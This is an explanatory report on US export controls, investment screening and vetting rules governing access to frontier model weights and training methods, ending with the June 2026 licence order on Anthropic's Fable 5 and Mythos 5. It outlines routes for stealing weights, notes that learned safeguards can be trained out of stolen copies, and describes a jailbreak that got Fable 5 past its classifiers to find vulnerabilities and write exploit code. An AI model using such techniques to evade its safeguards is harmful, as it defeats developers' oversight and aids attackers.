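# Controlling who can access frontier model weights through personnel and ownership rules

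## What are model weights and training methods, and who can get access to them?

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best ones available at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spend enormous sums to build them, and the US government now treats them as assets that rival states, especially China, should not obtain. Its response includes measures on chips, on who may work on a frontier model, and on who may own a share of the company that makes it.

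Personnel and ownership rules protect two assets. One is the finished model, which is a set of files. The other is the knowledge of how to produce such a model, some of which is recorded in code and documents and some of which staff know.

### Model weights

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and converts the result back into text. During training, the computer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors on a huge body of data, so engineers don't choose the values themselves. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the model's "knowledge".

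Once training ends, the weights are files that a computer can copy like any others. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a frontier model's files take up terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and expected them to grow. Sending that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard, but a portable drive can hold several terabytes and is easy to carry.

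A copy of a model's weights is worth far more than the effort of making it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who takes the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research. They still need computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). They also need to know the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they may be able to infer from the weight files.

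The copy also comes without most of the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are behaviours the model learned in training, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, and someone who holds the weights can train these away. The rest run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), for example, describes the company's reliance on monitoring and on keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round its protections. Neither works on a stolen copy, which runs on the thief's machines and sends the developer no data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

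Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They then lose control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and rules about staff or owners can no longer restrict access to the weights. Developers who keep their weights closed can limit access to a small group. OpenAI said in 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models to no outside company except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even inside a developer, according to RAND, most work with a model does not require full read access to the weights. Engineers can use an interface that runs the model and makes the weights harder to copy.

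### Training methods

Training methods are the knowledge needed to produce a model. Much of this knowledge falls under what a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic insights. The category covers model architectures, ways of cleaning data, findings about how performance grows with scale, and tricks for running a finished model cheaply. It also covers techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train it further. It excludes raw datasets and anything already public.

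Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. By one estimate, that requirement fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one model that becomes outdated, while a stolen method improves every model the thief trains with it afterwards. Applying the method takes chips, data and engineers, but a thief who lacks them can still sell it to someone who has them.

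Some knowledge of training methods is never written down. Researchers run many experiments, often unsuccessfully, and learn from them which ideas don't work, what a healthy training run looks like, and which setting to suspect when a run goes wrong. They pass this on by talking and working together. They have little reason to write down what the whole team already knows, and some of it would be hard to put into words. A company therefore cannot protect all its methods by securing its servers, and probably cannot list them all either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognise that something they know is a trade secret.

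The value of a method does not depend on its size. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind current language models, is a compact idea, and participants in the RAND workshop thought a similar insight could leak through an overheard phone call. Many people also need to know the methods to do their jobs. And someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques used to train the model.

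### How each can leave a company

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from phishing to armed break-ins, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways of stealing training methods. Six broad routes matter for judging rules about staff and owners.

The most direct route is copying by an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors and visitors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes that outsiders have to get through a company's defences, while insiders already have valid credentials and know its systems. The difference matters most for weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that a remote attacker must send the whole model out through the server's network, whereas someone on the premises could use a USB drive. Code and documents are smaller and even easier to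 copy. An insider may be a loyal employee whom a foreign service later bribes or threatens, or an agent from the start. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and would continue to. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

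Researchers who change jobs take no files and usually break no law, but they still know the training methods. They cannot take the weights this way, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. RAND's list of attack routes for weights does not include former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added that route for methods, and their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit it. Methods can also leak while a researcher is still employed, through a conference talk or a conversation with a stranger who knows what to ask.

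Cloud hosts, maintenance firms and data vendors may also have accounts on a developer's systems, so an attacker who cannot break into the developer directly may be able to take over a contractor's login. Suppliers can pass on training data, one ingredient of a good model, through ordinary sales without any theft. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes American firms that build this data and sell it to Chinese laboratories.

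A large shareholder can also learn about a company's work by bargaining for a board seat or for information rights, a contractual claim to regular reports on the business. Both give access to plans, budgets and technical briefings, so they are more likely to expose methods than weights. Both RAND studies also warn of investments or grants that look innocent but later give an adversary leverage to demand access. There is less evidence for this route than for the others. The example that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, an American accusation against the Chinese company Huawei, concerns business partnerships, not shareholdings.

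Hackers can steal weights or training methods without an insider's help. To steal weights, they must reach the servers that hold them and move the files out unnoticed, but to steal methods they may need only one researcher's laptop or the team's chat history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leading model that leaked. The public record is a weak guide because, according to national security experts RAND interviewed, the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. RAND grades defences against attackers on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5.

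The last route is through customer access. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains. The distiller opens customer accounts, asks a great many questions and collects the answers. Without obtaining the original weights, the distiller ends up with a different model that has its own weights and some of the first model's ability. A related technique uses a model's answers to reconstruct its weights. Researchers have used it to recover one component of OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, but RAND's experts differed widely on how much further anyone could take it.

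### The parties and their instruments

American officials direct most of their accusations at China. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models by distillation since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Part of its report is classified, so outsiders cannot check all of its evidence. The intelligence agencies are also useful to developers because they hold secret information about threats that the companies cannot normally see.

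Of the three main instruments, deemed export controls are the one that applies to staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is legally treated as having exported it to that person's country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, so an engineer on a work visa counts as one however long they have lived in the country. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad. Where the rules require a licence, the employer must get one or keep the technology away from that employee. The controls thus address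 copying by foreign employees and contractors, and what foreign researchers can take to their next job. An American employee needs no licence to see the technology, so the controls do not keep it from an American who intends to sell it, although passing it to a foreign buyer without a required licence would break the same rules. BIS also has no list entry in force that specifically covers closed weights, because in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created one, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

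Foreign investment screening addresses the risk from a company's owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and some minority stakes, for security risk. It can demand conditions, such as limits on what an investor may see, and the president can block a deal. Separate rules require companies that do classified work to reduce any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before the government will clear them. Both target investors or directors who could use a stake to learn a company's methods or press it for access.

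Security clearances and staff vetting are based on a person's history. A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information. Only US citizens are eligible, although the government gives non-citizens limited access in rare cases. Investigators look for planted employees and for those whom debt or a grievance has made easy to recruit. Clearance holders also promise lifelong secrecy, which still applies after they change jobs. Most work at AI companies is unclassified, though, so the companies mainly run their own checks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient against this kind of insider threat.

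None of the three instruments was designed to stop a hacker abroad, or a paying customer who distils a model by training another one on its outputs. Deemed export rules could apply to the customer only if the government treated using a model as receiving its technology.

### Holding the weights and using the model

When a customer sends a question to a hosted model, the developer's servers run the calculation and return only the answer. The customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The developer can log what a customer does and close the account, leaving the customer with only the answers already received. Someone with the weights can alter the model and run it indefinitely.

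Inside the developer, too, staff can use an internal model without being able to copy it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that internal versions may be more capable than the public ones and may lack their safeguards, so even an employee who can only use the model may get answers that no customer could.

A model's answer can also be controlled information in its own right, for instance if it explains how to design part of a missile. The law restricts that design whether it comes from a model or an engineer's notebook. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers, and each produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

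Recent government orders have blurred these distinctions. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered customers who would only have typed questions, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department had lifted the controls by June 30, according to an Anthropic post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

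One argument for treating use of a model like possession of its weights is that distillation lets a determined user copy part of the model's ability. *Harvard Law Review* expected Commerce to make this argument and thought it legally weak, since BIS had earlier said that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Use and possession also differ in practice. Someone distilling a model needs a great many of its answers, as well as the chips and engineers to train another model on them, and the developer may notice and cut off access. A thief with the weights needs none of those answers and can start using the model the same day.

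## When does showing a foreign employee technology count as an export?

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company that makes a deemed export by showing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, BIS justifies the rule by saying that there is no more effective way to pass on design know-how than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

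Under the rule, a company may still employ any foreign person who has permission to work in the United States. A similar rule applies abroad, so an American company's London office can make an export to India by showing controlled American technology to an Indian engineer on its staff.

### The steps of the test

A company first checks whether the EAR cover the information. They generally cover technology that is in the United States or came from there, but the State Department controls military technology and the Energy Department controls technology for making nuclear material. The EAR do not cover published information or fundamental research. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A paper written for publication is outside the EAR even if no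 journal accepts it. Much university research therefore needs no licence. A training method that an AI company keeps secret for commercial reasons does not qualify as fundamental research, which BIS distinguishes from proprietary research.

BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Anything the EAR cover but the list does not name is classified as EAR99, and companies can send it to most countries without a licence. Whether listed technology needs a licence depends on the destination country. An employer normally needs a licence to show something to an employee only if it would need one to send the same thing to the employee's country.

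The company must then work out whether it will release the technology. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns it through speech or writing, so a plant tour can be enough. The rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read, so a foreign employee may run a controlled program even if they are not allowed to read its source code.

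The recipient must also be a foreign person, a category that includes even tourists and diplomats. The person's other employer can matter too. If an Indian engineer used to work for an Indian organisation on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations, an American company can treat them like any other Indian citizen. But if the engineer is only on sabbatical from the organisation, BIS treats anything the company releases to them as released to the organisation, and requires a licence even for technology that other Indians may see without one.

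Finally, the release may fall under a licence exception, a standing permission for particular technologies and countries. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), some exceptions let companies release controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.

### Four hires

An American chip company may need an export licence to teach a foreign engineer to make gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel that carries it. Chipmakers use this design for their most advanced products. In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* listed the technology under control number 3E905 and required a licence to export it anywhere in the world. The rule exempted most foreign staff, but not people whose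 most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in country groups D:1 or D:5, which include China.

The last column of the table shows how the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons and related technical data, would apply to the same four people if the company also had a military project.

| New hire | Country that counts under the EAR | Licence needed to see gate-all-around technology? | Countries that count under the ITAR |
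|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | Yes | China |
| Chinese-born US permanent resident | None | No | None |
| Iranian-born citizen of Canada | Canada | No | Canada and Iran |
| French citizen | France | No | France |

The permanent resident may still hold a Chinese passport, but neither set of rules counts them as a foreign person. The licence requirement would also not apply to the Chinese citizen on a work visa if they had since gained permanent residency in Canada or Britain. BIS goes by a person's latest status, so it treats an Indian citizen with British residency as British, for example. Where a person's status is unclear, it considers their family, financial and professional ties.

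The two systems treat the Iranian-born engineer very differently. Under the ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. Giving up Iranian citizenship therefore makes no difference. University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds that the State Department considers country of birth. The company could let the engineer attend a meeting on advanced transistors without any paperwork, but showing them the technical data for a missile would be an export to Iran.

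### Applying for a licence

The company must apply to BIS before it shows the Chinese citizen the transistor technology. Each application can cover only one person. The company sends copies of the engineer's passport, visa and work permit, along with a résumé that lists place of birth, other citizenships, schools, jobs, publications and military service, and explains any gaps. It also sends a letter giving the address where the engineer will see the technology, the technology's control number, the engineer's duties and what the company hopes to gain from that work. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is too vague a description.

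BIS says its policy is to approve such applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. It also considers the licensing policy for the technology itself, which for exports of gate-all-around technology to China is a presumption of denial. BIS does not explain how it weighs the two policies. The company has to keep the engineer away from the controlled work while BIS decides.

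An approval usually carries three conditions. The company must report once a year whether the engineer's job or immigration status has changed. The engineer must certify in writing that they will not pass the technology on without authorisation where the EAR require it. The company must also have procedures that keep the engineer within the limits of the licence. The approval lapses if the visa or work permit does, and becomes unnecessary if the engineer gets a green card. If the engineer leaves, the company reports that too and, if it knows, where they went. BIS then closes the file, after which only the engineer's promise and general export law protect what they remember.

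Each application also includes a technology control plan, the company's written procedures for who may reach controlled technology. BIS looks for six elements:

- management's commitment to following the export rules
- physical security
- information security
- screening of personnel
- training
- a programme of self-evaluation

For the chip company, physical security might mean a locked area for the gate-all-around work, and information security might mean folders that only cleared project members can open. The plan has to keep the licensed engineer within the limits of the licence and also stop unlicensed colleagues from learning the technology. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades, and recommends that AI companies adopt them, with closer vetting for people with the most sensitive access.

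### Reporting in place of licences

American chipmakers already had Chinese engineers working on gate-all-around technology when BIS added it to the export control list. Requiring a licence for each engineer would have put the projects at risk, and BIS acknowledged that the companies struggled to hire and keep foreign experts. BIS instead issued a general licence, which anyone who meets its published terms can use without applying.

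The licence, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, covers employees and contractors from the D:1 and D:5 countries who were already working for a company on September 6, 2024. It extends to future versions of the technology, so these workers do not need new permission each time the process improves. It excludes anyone on BIS's lists of restricted parties, and no company can use it for chip work directed by a firm from one of those countries. An employer using the licence had to report to BIS within 60 days, and must report every year after that and whenever a covered worker's job ends. SIA (2024), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, asked BIS to clarify the last requirement.

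Whether an employee needs an individual licence can therefore depend on when they were hired. A Chinese engineer who joined in August 2024 can keep working on the technology under the general licence, but one who joined in October 2024 needs an individual licence.

BIS was more generous to quantum computing. Its general licence for the field has no hiring cut-off, because BIS thought requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to progress. More than half of American degrees in quantum information science go to temporary residents. But for equipment that prints metal parts, BIS said it lacked comparable information and imposed a deemed export requirement on staff from the two country groups. The rule an industry got depended in large part on how much it relied on foreign staff and whether BIS knew this.

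BIS also trusted the chip companies because they already limit access to their technology, vet their staff and require non-disclosure agreements to protect its commercial value. That is a fair argument about ordinary leaks, but it is weaker for an employee who works for a foreign government, since that person will sign the agreement and may pass the company's checks. Reports do give BIS a record of who has access, and for quantum staff it expressly kept the power to require a licence if an individual's access causes concern. But the employee stays in place until somebody notices a reason to act.

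### The first control on model weights

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created control number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

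BIS used the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its ability, because research had linked the two, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold above existing models because their weights were already stored on servers around the world. A company would need a licence to export weights above the threshold to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for everywhere else. An exception would let companies based in those 18 places store the weights abroad without a licence if they met security standards, except in the D:5 countries and Macau. BIS justified the strict rules on the grounds that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion might give a terrorist group the model permanently.

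BIS exempted open models because it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also give a published model a limited amount of further training without making the result subject to export controls. BIS exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open one as well, since there was little reason to steal them. In practice, the threshold for control would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger model.

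BIS classified the weights as "technology", which brought them under the deemed export rule. Without an exemption, an American AI company would have needed a licence for each foreign employee who could read the weights, and Chinese and Indian staff would have faced a presumption of denial. The regulation avoided this by exempting deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States or one of the 18 places. BIS's introduction to the rule described the exemption as covering anyone such companies employed. The narrower wording of the regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), left visiting researchers and short-term contractors less certain of being covered.

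The exemption depended on the employer. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in California could have worked freely with the weights at an American laboratory, but would have needed a licence to do so at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. The rule restricted where an American company could send its weights, but not which of its employees could work with them. This spared the companies a great deal of disruption, but the first American control on weights therefore did almost nothing to stop an insider at an American company from stealing them. Taking the weights abroad without a licence would still have been illegal, but this added little because theft was already illegal.

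4E091 also did not cover training methods. BIS reasoned that architectures and supporting code were often public or easy to reverse-engineer, and that an adversary could do little with them without either the weights or thousands of advanced chips. This seems inconsistent with its case for the deemed export rule, since colleagues can pick up training methods by working together but cannot memorise weights.

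### What BIS controls now

Companies never had to comply with the weights control. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that the earlier rules remained in force.

The Commerce Department had begun rescinding the rule but had not finished, though people often describe it as rescinded. According to a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, the department said the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. GAO accepted this, but also concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.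 The law firm Pillsbury reports that BIS had not submitted the order.

An AI company can therefore show its closed weights to all four engineers in the example without applying for a licence. It can also teach them its training methods, since no list entry names those either. But listed technology remains controlled, so a company that designs its own AI chips may still need a licence to share that technology with the Chinese citizen. SIPRI notes that a model, or the algorithms and data behind it, can also count as software or technology for another listed item, and that governments can control unlisted items based on who will use them or for what purpose.

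BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular transactions without BIS publishing a rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that BIS has increasingly used these letters, including to restrict some of Nvidia's chip exports to China. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic similarly restricted two AI models and covered the company's own foreign staff. Such a letter can therefore require licences for employees whom the 2025 rule exempted, and a company cannot prepare for it by reading the control list.

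### When the model supplies the technology

A foreign employee might also receive controlled technology from the model itself. Suppose the Chinese citizen on a work visa joins an AI company and tests an unreleased model by asking how to manufacture gate-all-around transistors. If the answer contains information necessary to make them, the engineer has read listed technology, which counts as a release. On this argument, the company has made a deemed export to China, although no colleague disclosed anything and nobody knew beforehand what the model would produce.

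The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised this possibility, according to *Harvard Law Review*. The journal objects to the broader claim that access to a model is itself an export. It compares such access to access to object code, which engineers can sometimes turn back into source code with great effort. The deemed export rule still excludes object code, and the journal sees no reason to treat model access more harshly because someone might laboriously extract the model's abilities. That objection does not apply to a single answer that already explains how to make a controlled item.

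The exclusion for published information still limits the argument, because a model that repeats a textbook has released nothing the EAR control. Answers are harder to classify when they combine public facts into something nobody has published, or when they draw on confidential material. Someone would have to compare each answer with the public record, and few companies could do that for every query. Just Security argues that the rules are a poor fit because their drafters had in mind separate transfers of fixed information between known parties.

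*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes adapting the technology control plan so that AI companies log what employees ask a model and what it answers. Ordinary plans log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was in no file. Most staff would never need to generate such material. The greatest risk lies with employees who test a model before release for help with weapons or cyberattacks, because they see any dangerous information it produces. An answer about weapons may fall under the ITAR instead of the EAR, and the company cannot always tell in advance which. The State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, so companies may have to exclude them from those tests, though not from using the model in general.

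## What happened when foreign persons were barred from two frontier models in June 2026?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Three days later, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the controls lasted 18 days.

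### The letter and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person close to the White House who said that Amazon told the government about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials.

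At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

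Companies can follow deemed export rules because they know the immigration status of the people they hire. Anthropic did not know its customers' citizenship and had no reliable way to check it in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because it would have missed a French student in Boston and shut out an American on holiday in Paris. The company therefore disabled both models for all users that evening and kept its older ones running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

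### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote, without giving evidence, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti's source gave a more specific reason, saying officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was or how it got in. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls.

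David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the risk minor and refused to fix the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration then reluctantly turned to export controls. Officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). One official told Axios that the administration intended the lockdown to last until it had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026).

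Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had kept Mythos from wide release because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of filters. When officials learned that someone had got past the filters, they could not know within a few days how much further the method would go. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

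Anthropic answered that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 when tested on the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence before ordering the shutdown. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

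More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it could help American adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Many of them work in the field Mythos was meant to serve.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. It is not relevant to the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, because a Mythos customer already had the model with fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak.

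Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was ordered to act and threatened with prosecution.

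### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily from the weekend onwards. On June 26, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

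The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. A Chinese engineer at a listed company could use that version while an American member of the public could not use Fable 5. This makes sense if the government cared most about knowing who the users were. As in the 2025 rule on model weights, a foreign person's access depended on their employer. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

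On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic published some of the details. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff for joint research. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to work towards a voluntary industry security standard. None of the published commitments concerns the nationality of employees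 or customers, although the order had applied only to foreign persons.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order, points out that Lutnick did not define either condition. He also did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The legal grounds

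Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send an is-informed letter if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

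Commerce had previously tried to control model weights but not a model as such, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The distinction matters because the EAR count information as technology only if some item requires it, and Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item for the two models. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed.

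The order also treated remote use as an export, although customers of Fable 5 receive no weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that letting someone use software on a provider's computers is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Companies that sell online software have relied on those opinions, which are still on BIS's website. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it. The bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, but the opinions are stronger evidence because they are BIS's own reading of its rules.

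Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS usually sends is-informed letters to restrict sales to specific buyers. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order also applied to Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that, but accepted that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk.

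In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

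The order probably had a stronger legal basis when applied to some of Anthropic's own staff, because an engineer who can read the source code or copy the weights receives something that BIS has treated as technology before. Engineers who only type questions into the model are in much the same legal position as customers.

Mayer Brown also suggested that BIS could reach the same end with less disruption by publishing a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, once it knows which technical features concern it. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a licence.

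### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its product relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside.

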